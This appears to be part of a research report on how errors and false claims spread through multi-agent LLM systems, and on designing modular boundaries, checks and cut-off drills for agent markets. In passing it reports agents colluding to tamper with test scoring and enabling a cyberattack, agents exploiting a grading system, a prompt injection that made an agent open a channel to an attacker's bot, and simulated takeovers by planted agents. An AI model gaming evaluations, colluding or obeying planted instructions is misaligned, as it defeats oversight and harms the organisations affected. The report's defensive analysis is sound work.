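Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one plausible but outdated notice in teams of agents built with six popular software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted it, even in some teams where certain agents were assigned to review the others' work. In chains, the notice spread from one agent to the next. In teams built around a central agent, it spread directly to all the workers once that agent had adopted it. In groups where every agent talks to every other, all of them adopted it within three rounds.

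The notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which probably gave it unusual authority. In a separate test that used ordinary messages, plain falsehoods seldom reached the final result, but falsehoods disguised to look legitimate usually did.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a contagion model to their results. The chance that an agent adopted the claim from one neighbour in one round ranged from 0.37, where every agent talked to every other, to 0.92 in a chain. Agents dropped the claim at a rate of at most 2.5 per cent per round. If bridge links between modules were equally unprotected, three links to different modules would take kt above 1, the point at which a failure can keep growing.

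Fewer links generally slowed the spread of errors. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes an experiment that started with fully connected groups and removed links at random until only a chain remained. One agent was made to give wrong answers to 500 questions that the groups had originally answered correctly. The damage shrank as links were removed and was up to 19 per cent smaller in the chain. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), unsupported claims spread least around a ring, more in a fully connected group, and most in a network with a few highly connected hubs.

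Yet Huang's chains suffered more than any other structure. One possible reason, given in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), is that sparse links limit the spread of errors but also make it harder for the group to correct them. The chains also divided the work by role, so no other agent produced the faulty agent's part.

### What separation does to performance

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison of performance. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks covered financial analysis, web research, office work, software repair, command-line work and crafting objects in Minecraft. All the structures had the same tools and total computing budget.

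The separate agents come closest to complete division because they never exchanged messages, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. The last column of the table is calculated from the average success rates.

| Structure | Average success | Turns per task | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 |
| Separate agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 |
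| All agents linked | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator and workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and linked workers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 |

Separating the agents reduced average success by about a fifth compared with linking them all, but it also cut the number of turns by more than half. The loss depended heavily on the task. Compared with the best-performing connected team, separate agents scored 13 per cent lower on financial analysis, 40 per cent lower on web research and 51 per cent lower on crafting. On command-line tasks, separate agents did slightly better than a single agent, while teams with a coordinator did 19 per cent worse.

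These figures are poor estimates of c for a modular network, because modules keep the links inside each group. They also include the effect of dividing one computing budget among several agents. Designers can still use the reason the figures differ. Several agents can study a company's filings, news and operations in parallel, whereas crafting an object is a sequence of steps that one agent can carry out. On the crafting tasks, every kind of team did at least 39 per cent worse than a single agent. A boundary that cuts such a sequence in two will probably reduce performance substantially, so it is better to put boundaries between jobs than within them.

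Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These numbers are estimates of extra work, based on records of the text the agents produced, not counts of wrong answers. Failures rose by only 18 per cent, as the table shows, and the amplification measure had no significant effect of its own on success.

Teams brought little benefit where a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This finding held up best under the researchers' statistical checks. The strongest models they used were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models pass that mark on many more tasks. Keeping agents apart may therefore reduce performance less than it did in 2025 for work that one agent can finish alone. This wouldn't help a marketplace, because even highly capable buyers need sellers.

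More communication does not always produce better answers. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which each agent held part of the information needed to solve a problem. The agents exchanged the right pieces but often failed to combine them. An operator should check whether communication across a planned boundary improves the final work before deciding to preserve it.

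### The central agent as filter and weak point

A central agent can catch its workers' mistakes. Kim's teams with a central agent contradicted themselves at a rate of 9.1 per cent, compared with 16.8 per cent for agents working separately, and they left out necessary context about a third as often. But they solved no more tasks than teams whose members checked each other.

The central agent's own errors are dangerous because nothing filters them. In two of Xie's frameworks, a false claim reached an average of 10 to 16 per cent of the agents when it began with a worker, and all of them when it began with the central agent.

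In one of those frameworks, an error reached 100 per cent of agents when it started at the central agent, but 9.7 per cent when it started at a worker. Suppose these figures hold for a central agent with ten workers, and each agent starts errors equally often. The central agent then accounts for about half of the total spread, so halving its error rate would reduce the spread about as much as halving the error rates of all ten workers.

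Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. In two teams, programming scores fell to 22.0 and 25.3 out of 100 when the agent that assigned the work was faulty, compared with 26.8 and 29.3 when the agent that did the work was faulty. Workers tend to follow bad instructions because their role is to carry out the instructions they receive.

A checker is safer if it does not also assign the work. Giving each module its own checker would confine a bad checker's errors to one module, but checkers that run on the same model will tend to miss the same mistakes.

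### Checks at the handover

Huang's team tried two remedies on a three-agent programming chain. They told every agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected every message. Without the remedies, the chain scored 76.2 with no faulty agent and 43.3 with one. With both remedies, the score with one faulty agent rose to 75.0. The score with no faulty agent was 76.8, so the remedies did not reduce accuracy, though the inspector still had to read every message.

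Xie and colleagues measured that expense for a more elaborate check. Their software splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks any claim that contradicts a confirmed one and sends it back for correction. For claims it can neither confirm nor contradict, it has three settings: pass them on with a warning label, verify only those from influential agents, or verify them all. The table shows results averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of planted falsehood. Providers measure and bill for text in tokens, which are fragments of words.

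| Check | Runs with a usable result free of the falsehood | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim check, uncertain claims labelled | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim check, influential agents verified | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim check, all uncertain claims verified | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Guard that judges whole messages | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
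| Guard on permitted routes | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The lightest claim check seems the best choice for most work. Verifying every uncertain claim used 2.7 times as many tokens to gain five percentage points, which might make sense for payments. The guard that judged whole messages kept the falsehood out of 79 per cent of final results, but usually by stopping the work, so an operator who counted only infections would have mistaken it for a success.

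Detecting a false claim did little good when the system still let it through. When the researchers left detection running but removed the blocking, 3.1 per cent of results were free of the falsehood, compared with 2.2 per cent with no protection. Detection without blocking also used almost five times as many tokens as no protection.

Speed also matters because agents build on what they have accepted. In one workflow, a correction at the second step came after an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds for a correction at the sixth step.

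No single check covers every fault. In Zhou's main test of remedies, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 68 per cent of 106 failed runs. Checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued only the other 32 per cent. Using both methods raised the success rate to 100 per cent under the faults tested.

That worked only while an uncorrupted source remained. The combined remedies rescued all 18 runs of the chain when the fault corrupted only the first delivery, but none when it also corrupted the repeat delivery. The team with the extra link survived that second fault but failed in all 18 runs when the fault affected every route.

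Fetching evidence again only when the first copy fails a check also requires fairly few extra network requests. In runs without faults, a chain that did this made 11 requests, compared with 13 when it always fetched evidence twice. These figures imply that the extra link itself added about two requests to each run.

### Harmful messages in large populations

Large groups of agents can already coordinate on something harmful. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking, and this led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The case does not show whether dividing the agents into separate groups would have stopped them,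 because there was no comparison with the same agents divided that way.

Simulations can follow a message through far more agents. According to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), the 2024 experiment Agent Smith showed that harmful behaviour can spread among agents that meet in random pairs. The title of the Agent Smith paper refers to a million agents and exponential spread. Random pairing gives every agent a route to every other, so the experiment shows a risk in networks without boundaries but doesn't test whether modules would contain the spread.

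Passaro and colleagues varied the network connecting 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents, which met in pairs and tried to choose the same one of two words. Each agent followed fixed rules based on how one of four older models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B or Phi-4) would choose given the agent's last five encounters. For three of the models, the population agreed fastest when any two agents could meet. With four links per agent, agreement took up to 12 times as long on QwQ, but with 16 links it took at most 1.8 times as long.

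The researchers then added agents that always promoted the losing word, to find how many would overturn an established choice. In a network with hubs, the median was 3 per cent of the population if these agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they had few links. The share needed varied widely. Some choices collapsed without any opposition, and a few survived until every agent was promoting the losing word.

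When the agents attempting a takeover were placed at random, fewer links often made it easier. The median share of agents needed to overturn the word that Phi-4 agents preferred was 29 per cent in a fully connected population and 13 per cent with four links per agent. For GPT-4o the share fell from 17 to 12 per cent, but for Llama it rose from 24 to 31 per cent. A network with few links could therefore be both slower to agree and easier to capture, whereas limiting links is usually expected to slow agreement but make capture harder.

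A likely reason is that these agents need repeated persuasion, whereas one exposure can be enough to pass on a false claim. If 16 per cent of a fully connected population promotes the losing word, everyone meets that word in about 16 per cent of encounters. If each agent instead has four neighbours, about 12 per cent of agents would have at least two neighbours who promote the word. Those agents may switch and then help to persuade others.

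Small modules could be easier to capture, although the simulations did not include any. If a module contains a tenth of all agents and 16 per cent of its members are enough to capture it, an attacker needs only 1.6 per cent of the whole population to do so. Whether the takeover spreads then depends on the bridge links between modules. A boundary could thus make a partial takeover easier but a complete one harder.

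Structure sometimes changed which word won. With GPT-4o's rules, "tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5 per cent of runs when any two agents could meet, but "short" won at least 94.5 per cent of runs when each agent had four links. An operator can't assume that agents tested in one structure will behave the same way in another.

### Placing a fault before launch

None of the experiments that compared structures divided agents into modules joined by a few bridge links. The team experiments mostly gave short tasks to fewer than ten agents, which usually ran on the same model. The large simulations used fixed rules for choosing between two words. Reid and colleagues list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps that must be closed for their proposed controls to work.

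Newer models won't necessarily make a structure safer. Meiklejohn reports on MAS-FIRE, a 2026 experiment in which one agent was told to trust another without question. Teams on GPT-5 scored 6.3 per cent for robustness, while teams on DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6 per cent, apparently because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more faithfully. In Zhou's experiment, changing the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs, while adding the extra link, which supplied missing information, rescued 19 to 27 per cent.

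A designer therefore has to test the actual agents in the proposed structure. The test should run in a copy of the system that can't reach real customers, money or outside networks:

1. Run the modules on ordinary work with no fault, and count the correct results. Then remove the boundaries and run the same work again. The difference is an estimate of c.
2. Place a known fault in one agent in one module. A harmless false fact about an invented company is a good choice, because it is easy to trace even when agents reword it.
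3. Count the modules in which any agent relies on the false fact, and record when each one first does so.
4. Count the correct results lost, with the boundaries in place and without them.
5. Repeat with the fault in an ordinary agent, in a hub and in an agent on a bridge link.
6. Repeat everything with all the modules on one model, and then with different models in different modules.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* suggests two useful measures: the time an error takes to reach half the agents and the share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour. The operator can compare the first directly with the time needed to notice a failure and close the links.

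Planting a false fact tests only for contagion. To test for overload, the designer can stop an agent at a busy time. To test for missing input, the designer can withhold a data feed. To test for a shared flaw, the designer can close all the bridge links and give every module the same misleading document. Failures cannot spread between modules when the links are closed, so running this test on one model and then on a mix of models shows how many separate failures the mix prevents. If seven of eight modules fail on one model and six fail on a mix, the mix has prevented one failure.

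Mixing models may also reduce performance. In 13 of Kim's trials with mixed models on web research, teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model. Teams whose members debated as equals scored 2 points higher.

A count of failures has to include wrong answers as well as stopped work. In Zhou's experiment, 21 per cent of the failed runs with complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble, and that share rose to 76 per cent when part of a message was missing. The extra link removed many of the obvious failures but few of the silent ones, which then made up about half of the remaining failures. The link could also hide errors inside the team. In one test, every run with the extra link succeeded, although an agent had accepted bad evidence in 97 per cent of them.

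If a fault never crosses a boundary in 30 independent runs, the chance of a crossing in any one run could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Showing that the chance is probably below 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a crossing. Running agents costs much less than blacking out a power grid to test it, so this many runs is usually practical for the most important boundaries.

Suppose a test represents one day of trading. Without a fault, the agents complete 1,000 jobs correctly when undivided and 970 when divided into modules, so c is 3 per cent. With a fault, they complete 400 when undivided and 820 when divided. The fault therefore reduces output by 0.6 of a day's work without modules and by 0.15 with them, so the modules prevent a loss of 0.45. Division is worthwhile if such faults happen more often than about once in 15 days. If each fault goes unnoticed for ten days and does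 the same damage every day, the threshold falls to about once in 150 days.

The test can't measure p, the chance of a real failure on any given day, because the designer decides when the fault occurs. That number has to come from records of the live system.

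## Setting boundaries in a live agent economy and checking that they hold

A structure that passes its tests can still decay once agents start trading, because companies open new links, suppliers merge and agents find shortcuts. Researchers have proposed several kinds of boundary for agent economies, but nobody has yet used one of these boundaries at scale, so the evidence mostly covers what each would separate, who could enforce it and how similar boundaries have failed.

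### Sandbox economies and their walls

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues classify sandbox economies by whether they were designed and how permeable they are. In an unplanned, fully permeable one, AI agents trade in the ordinary economy. A designed, completely sealed one would suit experiments, but the researchers call it useless as a market because agents need to deal with people and businesses outside it to be of value. The realistic choices lie between these two extremes.

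No single actor controls how permeable the boundary is. A bank that refuses to deal with agents tightens it slightly, but may lose the business to a bank that accepts them. The protection also depends on how much of the economy moves into the sandbox. If most commerce takes place there, a crash in the sandbox is a crash of the whole economy, even if the boundary holds.

One way to lower permeability is to give agents a separate currency, which their owners could exchange for ordinary money under supervision. Suppose agents hold the equivalent of $1 billion and the exchange converts at most 1 per cent of that a day. No more than $10 million a day could leave in a panic, but converting everything would take 100 days, and a company that had earned money in the sandbox might be unable to pay its staff. A separate currency also would not stop false claims or malicious instructions, which can cross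 without any payment.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest several specialised currencies, each serving one community or goal, partly to keep a failure in one from spreading to the others. Of their proposals, this comes closest to dividing an economy into modules. They draw on existing community currencies, for which some designers recommend banning or tightly limiting exchange with other currencies. This keeps trade local, but members give up whatever outsiders sell better or more cheaply.

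The researchers recommend starting with supervised pilots, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy or a farming district's water. A pilot of that size could directly measure the exchange lost to a boundary, but it would show little about whether a boundary holds when thousands of companies have reasons to cross it.

### Gateways between sub-markets

In their next paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that many narrow agents might together acquire general abilities that none of them has alone. They therefore want boundaries to contain capabilities as well as failures.

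The proposed market would be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and a person would check consequential outputs before they took effect. Firewalls would also divide the market into sub-markets. For example, an agent that runs code could not directly call an agent that holds data, and would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway.

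The researchers call the central difficulty the "leakage problem". The market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but every channel through which it does so can also let harm out. People can also realistically check only a small share of the agents' outside actions, because each check takes time. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request clears 240 in an eight-hour day, so a market of 10,000 agents that each take ten outside actions a day would need more than 400 reviewers.

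Competition makes thorough safety checks harder to sustain, because an agent that runs them is slower and more expensive and may lose customers to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues propose certifying safer agents in the hope that buyers will pay more for them, but they concede that an agent's risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

Whoever runs the gateways would enforce all this, using a registry that ties each agent, including agents created by other agents, to a legal owner. That gives the enforcer a great deal of power. The paper warns that a company or a group of agents could capture the central infrastructure and disable its protections or turn them against others. The design also assumes that failures in its several layers of defence are largely uncorrelated, which is doubtful if the AI systems that oversee the market run on the same model as the agents they watch.

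### Who can enforce a boundary

Reid and colleagues start from a more practical point, which is how much authority the parties to an interaction share. Their three settings call for different boundaries:

| Setting | What the boundary separates | Who enforces it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own agents | Tasks, permissions and customers' data | The company | Slower handovers and staff time |
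| Several companies under shared rules | Each company's agents from the others', except on approved channels | The companies by contract, the platform through its software | Negotiating the rules, and delays to trade |
| The open internet | One organisation's agents from unknown agents | The organisation, and only for its own agents | Agents that can do much less |

A company can give each agent narrower permissions than the agent that delegated work to it, and ensure that shutting down one agent also shuts down those it started. Companies under shared rules can restrict agents to monitored channels, require a pause between a decision and the resulting trade, and allow a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. These delays give people time to stop a mistake, but they slow down buyers who need something immediately.

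On the open internet, an organisation can restrict its agents to a few tasks and tools, which gives up most of their flexibility, or it can adopt voluntary standards that let agents prove who is responsible for them. The technical standards are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials agents would need. The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, whose free, automatic certificates helped make encrypted websites almost universal.

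The Gradient Institute's approach seems the most useful starting point for an operator today because it involves identifying who can apply each control. A firewall between sub-markets is of little use if half the traffic runs over systems the market's operator doesn't own.

### The case for open connection

Common protocols greatly reduce the work of connecting agents. If 100 companies' buying agents and 50 companies' selling agents use different formats, connecting every buyer to every seller takes up to 5,000 adapters. With one shared format, each company needs only one adapter, or 150 in all. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues recommend open standards for this reason and warn that without them the agent economy could break up into "walled gardens".

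Buyers also benefit from choice. Suppose 20 sellers' prices for the same job are spread randomly between $100 and $200. A buyer who can reach all 20 pays about $105 on average for the cheapest. If the market is split into four modules of five sellers, the buyer pays about $117, or 11 per cent more.

The actual difference could be larger, because sellers with few rivals may raise their prices. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 per cent where two or three competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Those algorithms were not language models, but agents in small modules would also have few rivals. The company that controls a module's gateway could also charge tolls or favour its own agents, and describe either as a safety measure.

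Open connections can also make agents safer. Criminals who move between banks are easier to catch if the banks compare what they see. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data.

These arguments are strong, but several don't require every link to be open. Two agents can use the same message format without having permission to contact each other, much as two phones can use the same network while one blocks the other's calls. Common formats also make it easier to filter messages and to join up logs from different companies. The hardest loss to avoid is the value of dealing with strangers, but an operator can preserve much of it by letting price quotes and orders cross module boundaries as forms with fixed fields, while restricting free text. Buyers would still see all 20 prices but would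 lose the deals that need a conversation, such as an unusual order or a negotiated contract. The value of those deals will vary by market.

### How boundaries fail

Some links form without anyone deciding to create them. A company may build a service agent for human customers and treat it as part of a closed system. When a customer uses an agent to contact it, the company becomes linked to a system it doesn't control. Agents from different teams can also affect each other through a shared calendar or document, and Reid and colleagues point out that software suppliers are adding agents to everyday office products by default.

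A limit on links that looks safe can fail if some links are unrecorded. In the earlier example of contagion, 20 links per module kept the average failure to five modules. If each module also has ten unrecorded links, the true number is 30, and only the size of the network limits the spread.

Agents with different names may have the same owner or depend on the same service. Security researchers found that the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. If a rule allowed each agent five bridge links, the average owner could have about 440 links. Two payment agents with different brands may send every transaction through the same processor, so a failure there would stop both.

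Companies also add links on purpose, because each company gains from its own connections while others bear part of the risk. No single link looks dangerous, and the person who approves a link has usually seen only that one.

Finally, agents can get around boundaries. Zenity Labs, a security company, planted instructions that made an agent set up a new chat connection and receive messages through it from an attacker's bot. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent exploited the grading system, the trick spread in 27 minutes, and 14 per cent of the agents cheated. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating, which is a good reason to keep a reporting channel open even when other links are closed.

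The ban on cheating was only an instruction, but a boundary that everyone believes to be physical can be just as weak. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. In Anthropic's cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

### Finding the links that exist

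A checking routine has to begin with an inventory of links and shared services. For each link, the operator needs to know who owns each end, what can cross it, which shared services it relies on and who can close it. For each service, the operator should ask the supplier which other companies the service depends on, since the brand name may not show this.

Written records won't be enough, because documentation easily stops matching the software it describes, even when no AI is involved. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) notes this in reporting the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts. It is therefore worth making a second inventory from network traffic and comparing it with the written one.

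Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check how many of a second catch carry marks. Suppose companies declare 40 links, traffic records show 50, and 25 appear in both lists. The traffic records include 25 of the 40 declared links, or 62.5 per cent. If they include the same share of all links, the total is 50 ÷ 0.625 = 80. The two lists together contain 65, so about 15 links are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because links that someone wants to hide tend to be absent from both lists.

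Traffic records can expose private information, and Jenkins and colleagues warn that the logging needed for accountability can become surveillance. For the inventory, an operator mostly needs to know which agents were in contact, when and in what format. It can store message contents separately, for a shorter time, and open them only to investigate an incident.

### Keeping new links within a limit

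A platform operator can enforce a limit on each type of channel between modules, so that a link needs more than the approval of the two companies that want it. The limit should apply to each legal owner, because an owner could otherwise get around it by registering more agents.

Links should also expire. If companies open two links a week and never close any, they have 104 after a year. If each link lapses after 90 days unless someone renews it, and nobody renews the unused ones, there are never many more than 26 unused links. Renewal is a convenient time to check whether the owner, the model or the permitted content has changed.

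In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-consequence tasks and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. An operator could apply the same idea to undeclared links, but it would work only if inspections found them often enough. If an undeclared link is worth $1,000 to a company and inspectors find one in ten such links, the deposit has to exceed $10,000 to make concealment unprofitable.

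Refusals need to be quick and open to appeal. Otherwise companies will have more reason to go through resellers that the operator doesn't know about.

### Drills that cut a module off

An inventory is a prediction about what will happen when the links close. The best way to test it is to close them on a live module, for a short time and under supervision:

1. Write down which work should stop, which should continue and for how long.
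2. Give the order to close the links, and time how long it takes until the last message crosses.
3. Once the links are closed, put a harmless marked record inside the module, such as an entry for an invented product.
4. Keep the module apart for ten minutes, and count correct results inside and outside it.
5. Search for the marked record in other modules. If it turns up there before the links reopen, it crossed by a route that is missing from the inventory.
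6. Reopen the links one at a time, and correct the inventory wherever the prediction was wrong.

The time the second step takes matters a great deal. If the number of affected agents doubles every 10 seconds, closing the links a minute late multiplies that number by 64. Agents in the middle of a task are a likely cause of delay. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that checks its spending limit only at the start of a negotiation. Its owner later cuts the limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent still closes a deal above $10,000. An agent that checks its permissions only at the start of a task might also keep using a link after the operator has withdrawn permission.

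Short drills sacrifice little output. If cutting off a module halves its output and doesn't affect the others, a ten-minute drill every month loses five minutes' output, or about 0.01 per cent of the module's monthly total. But a ten-minute drill won't expose a stock that runs out after an hour, so the operator also needs to run a longer drill occasionally. Where an interruption could injure someone or permanently lose data, the operator should rehearse on a copy first.

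Companies that know the date of a drill can prepare for it, for instance by moving urgent work to another module the night before. Some agents may also behave differently if they detect a test. Mixing announced and unannounced drills would give a more accurate result, provided the companies have agreed to the conditions beforehand.

Publishing the results lets customers and insurers compare platforms. Useful figures include the closing time, the share of work that continued and the number of unrecorded routes found. An operator that searches harder will find more of these routes and could look worse than a careless rival, so operators should also publish how they searched. Until a weakness is fixed, its exact location should be shared only with those who can fix it.

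### What the law already requires

Existing law covers parts of this routine, mainly in finance. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires records, technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release. Jenkins and colleagues explain that the Act divides these duties among roles such as provider, deployer and importer, which don't fit easily when a workflow passes through many companies' agents. They call for an analysis of cascades before deployment.

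The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company cannot use it to recover business lost in a cascade.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is the nearest match to the routine. In the United States, Regulation SCI sets similar duties for stock exchanges and other central parts of the securities market.

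| Step | Closest existing duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | EU financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts | Links without a contract, and most other industries |
| Limits on new links | EU financial firms must assess their dependence on a provider before signing for critical services | Any cap on the number of links |
| Cut-off drills | EU financial firms must test their continuity plans every year, and US exchanges must test backup systems with selected members | Cutting off a working group of agents |
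| Published results | Providers of high-risk AI must report serious incidents to EU authorities | Public reports of drills |

Some laws encourage or require more connection. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, requires the largest messaging services to interoperate with rivals that request it, subject to security safeguards. Competing platforms that agreed to restrict links might also have to show that they weren't restricting competition.

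Voluntary standards go further in some respects. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires companies that adopt it to log the chain of agents' actions, which would help with an inventory. In most agent markets, though, contracts will have to require participation in drills. A platform can make participation a condition of entry, as Reid and colleagues suggest for joint testing, but that doesn't bind agents that reach its members from outside.

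## A worked example: how many modules for one agent market

An operator who can enforce boundaries still has to decide how many modules to create. This example uses an invented market in which 10,000 agents buy and sell supplies for their owners. It shows how the parts of the decision fit together, but a real operator would have to replace every number.

### Damage against lost exchange

All costs are shares of the market's yearly output. If the market produces $1 billion a year, a cost of 0.01, or 1 per cent, is $10 million a year.

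Suppose the operator divides the market into m equal modules. On average, a spreading failure starts somewhere in the market once every ten years and takes down only the module where it starts. Failure of the whole market would do damage equal to a year's output. Damage is proportional to the square of the share that fails, so losing a tenth of the market does a hundredth as much damage as losing all of it. The average annual damage is therefore 0.1/m² of a year's output.

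The square comes from research on power grids. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014), in *Does size matter?*, defined the cost of a blackout as the power lost multiplied by its duration. Without direct data on duration, they assumed it grows in proportion to the blackout's size, so a blackout twice as large has four times the cost. One of the researchers gave a reason in Claims Journal's *Researchers Find Smaller Power Grids Could Reduce Blackout Risk* (2014), saying that large blackouts need more crews and take longer to get under control, while surrounding regions can help after a small one. Healthy modules of agents could help in the same way by supplying clean copies.

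Boundaries also cost exchange. Suppose they let standard orders through but stop the deals that need a conversation, and that losing all of those deals would cost 2 per cent of output. If an agent's best partner is equally likely to be anywhere in the market, a share 1 − 1/m of those deals would have crossed a boundary. The total yearly cost is therefore

0.1/m² + 0.02(1 − 1/m)

The last column of the table adds the cost of reserves, which comes next. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

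| Modules | Damage from failures | Lost exchange | Total | Total with reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 0 | 10.00% | 10.05% |
| 2 | 2.50% | 1.00% | 3.50% | 3.60% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 1.50% | 2.13% | 2.33% |
| 6 | 0.28% | 1.67% | 1.94% | **2.24%** |
| 10 | 0.10% | 1.80% | **1.90%** | 2.40% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 1.90% | 1.93% | 2.93% |

Splitting the market in two removes three-quarters of the expected damage. The total of expected damage and lost performance is lowest at ten modules. Going from ten to twenty would prevent further damage worth 0.075 per cent of output but increase lost performance by 0.1 per cent of output.

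The minimum is very flat. With five or more modules, the loss is within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest possible, and even with 10,000 modules of one agent each, it would be only 2 per cent. This suggests that the formula leaves something out.

### Reserves

A module needs spare capacity to run alone. Suppose each module keeps five standby agents, whatever its size, at a cost of 0.05 per cent of the market's output. Reserves for ten modules then cost 0.5 per cent, and the best number of modules falls to six, at a total cost of 2.24 per cent.

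Cloud engineers face a similar choice. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) describes how to divide a service into cells, each a complete copy that serves some customers. A failure in one cell affects 10 per cent of customers if there are ten cells and 1 per cent if there are a hundred. AWS advises making a cell large enough for the biggest customer and for economies of scale, but small enough to test at full load. It gives no formula, because the best size depends on the service.

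The same guidance gives a reason to doubt the example's cost for reserves. A service that runs on 30 machines may still need only 30 after it is divided into cells, apart from the layer that directs each request to its cell. If reserves cost nothing extra, the best number of modules goes back to ten. However, customers of a cloud service rarely need anything from customers in another cell, so dividing them loses almost no exchange. In the agent market, lost exchange is the largest cost at any number of modules above three.

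### Boundaries that leak

Unrecorded links and shared services let some failures cross module boundaries. Suppose that one spreading failure in five crosses every boundary and takes down the whole market. Such a failure happens once in fifty years and costs an average of 2 per cent of output a year, however many modules there are. Without reserves, the cost at ten modules rises from 1.90 to 3.88 per cent.

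The best number of modules falls only slightly, to eight, which is better than ten by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Halving the leaks would save about 1 percentage point, roughly 25 times as much as going from five modules to ten. An operator with leaky boundaries should therefore look for the leaks before adjusting the number of modules.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated failures among 4,000 agents in which each failed agent would at first bring down two others on average. A large outbreak reached about 80 per cent of an undivided population, and 40, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of one divided into 2, 4, 8 and 16 sealed modules. This supports the assumption that doubling the number of modules halves the share hit, but the assumption holds only for a failure that starts in one place. An attacker who starts in five of ten modules at once hits half the market, which under the square rule does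 25 times as much damage as hitting one module.

Failures can also spread between modules through messages. If the operator seals the technical links but leaves agents free to persuade one another across the whole market, m does not limit the size of an outbreak in Nagaraj and Lee's model. When each persuaded agent persuades 1.2 others on average, a large outbreak reaches at least 31 per cent of all agents. The invented market would lose about a tenth of a year's output in each such outbreak, compared with a hundredth in a failure contained in one of ten modules.

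### A fault that every module shares

Now suppose that all the agents run on one model, and that once in twenty years a fault in it disables them all. This loses a year's output every twenty years, or 5 per cent a year, whatever m is. With ten modules, the total loss is then 6.90 per cent a year, most of it from a fault that the boundaries don't contain.

The operator could instead use four model families, each running a quarter of the agents. If each family has its own fault once in twenty years and the faults are independent, there are four times as many faults, but each affects a quarter of the market and does a sixteenth of the damage. The expected yearly loss is 4 × 0.05/16, or 1.25 per cent of output, compared with 5 per cent for a single family. Using four families is worthwhile as long as it reduces the market's output by less than the difference, 3.75 per cent.

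Two of these assumptions are optimistic. Real models share many of their errors, and if half of each family's faults hit all four families at once, the loss is 3.13 per cent instead of 1.25. The less popular families may also be less reliable. If each had a fault four times as often, the whole reduction in loss would disappear.

Ten modules also don't divide evenly among four families. Eight modules, two to a family, fit better, with almost the same amount of lost exchange and almost the same containment of failures.

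### How fast damage grows

The square rule is borrowed from blackouts, and damage might instead grow only in proportion to the share that fails. Cabrales and colleagues assumed this for banks when they measured damage by the expected number of defaults. They added that if ten defaults did society much more than ten times the harm of one, very large shocks would deserve more weight.

With proportional damage, the total cost of the basic version becomes

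0.1/m + 0.02(1 − 1/m) = 0.02 + 0.08/m

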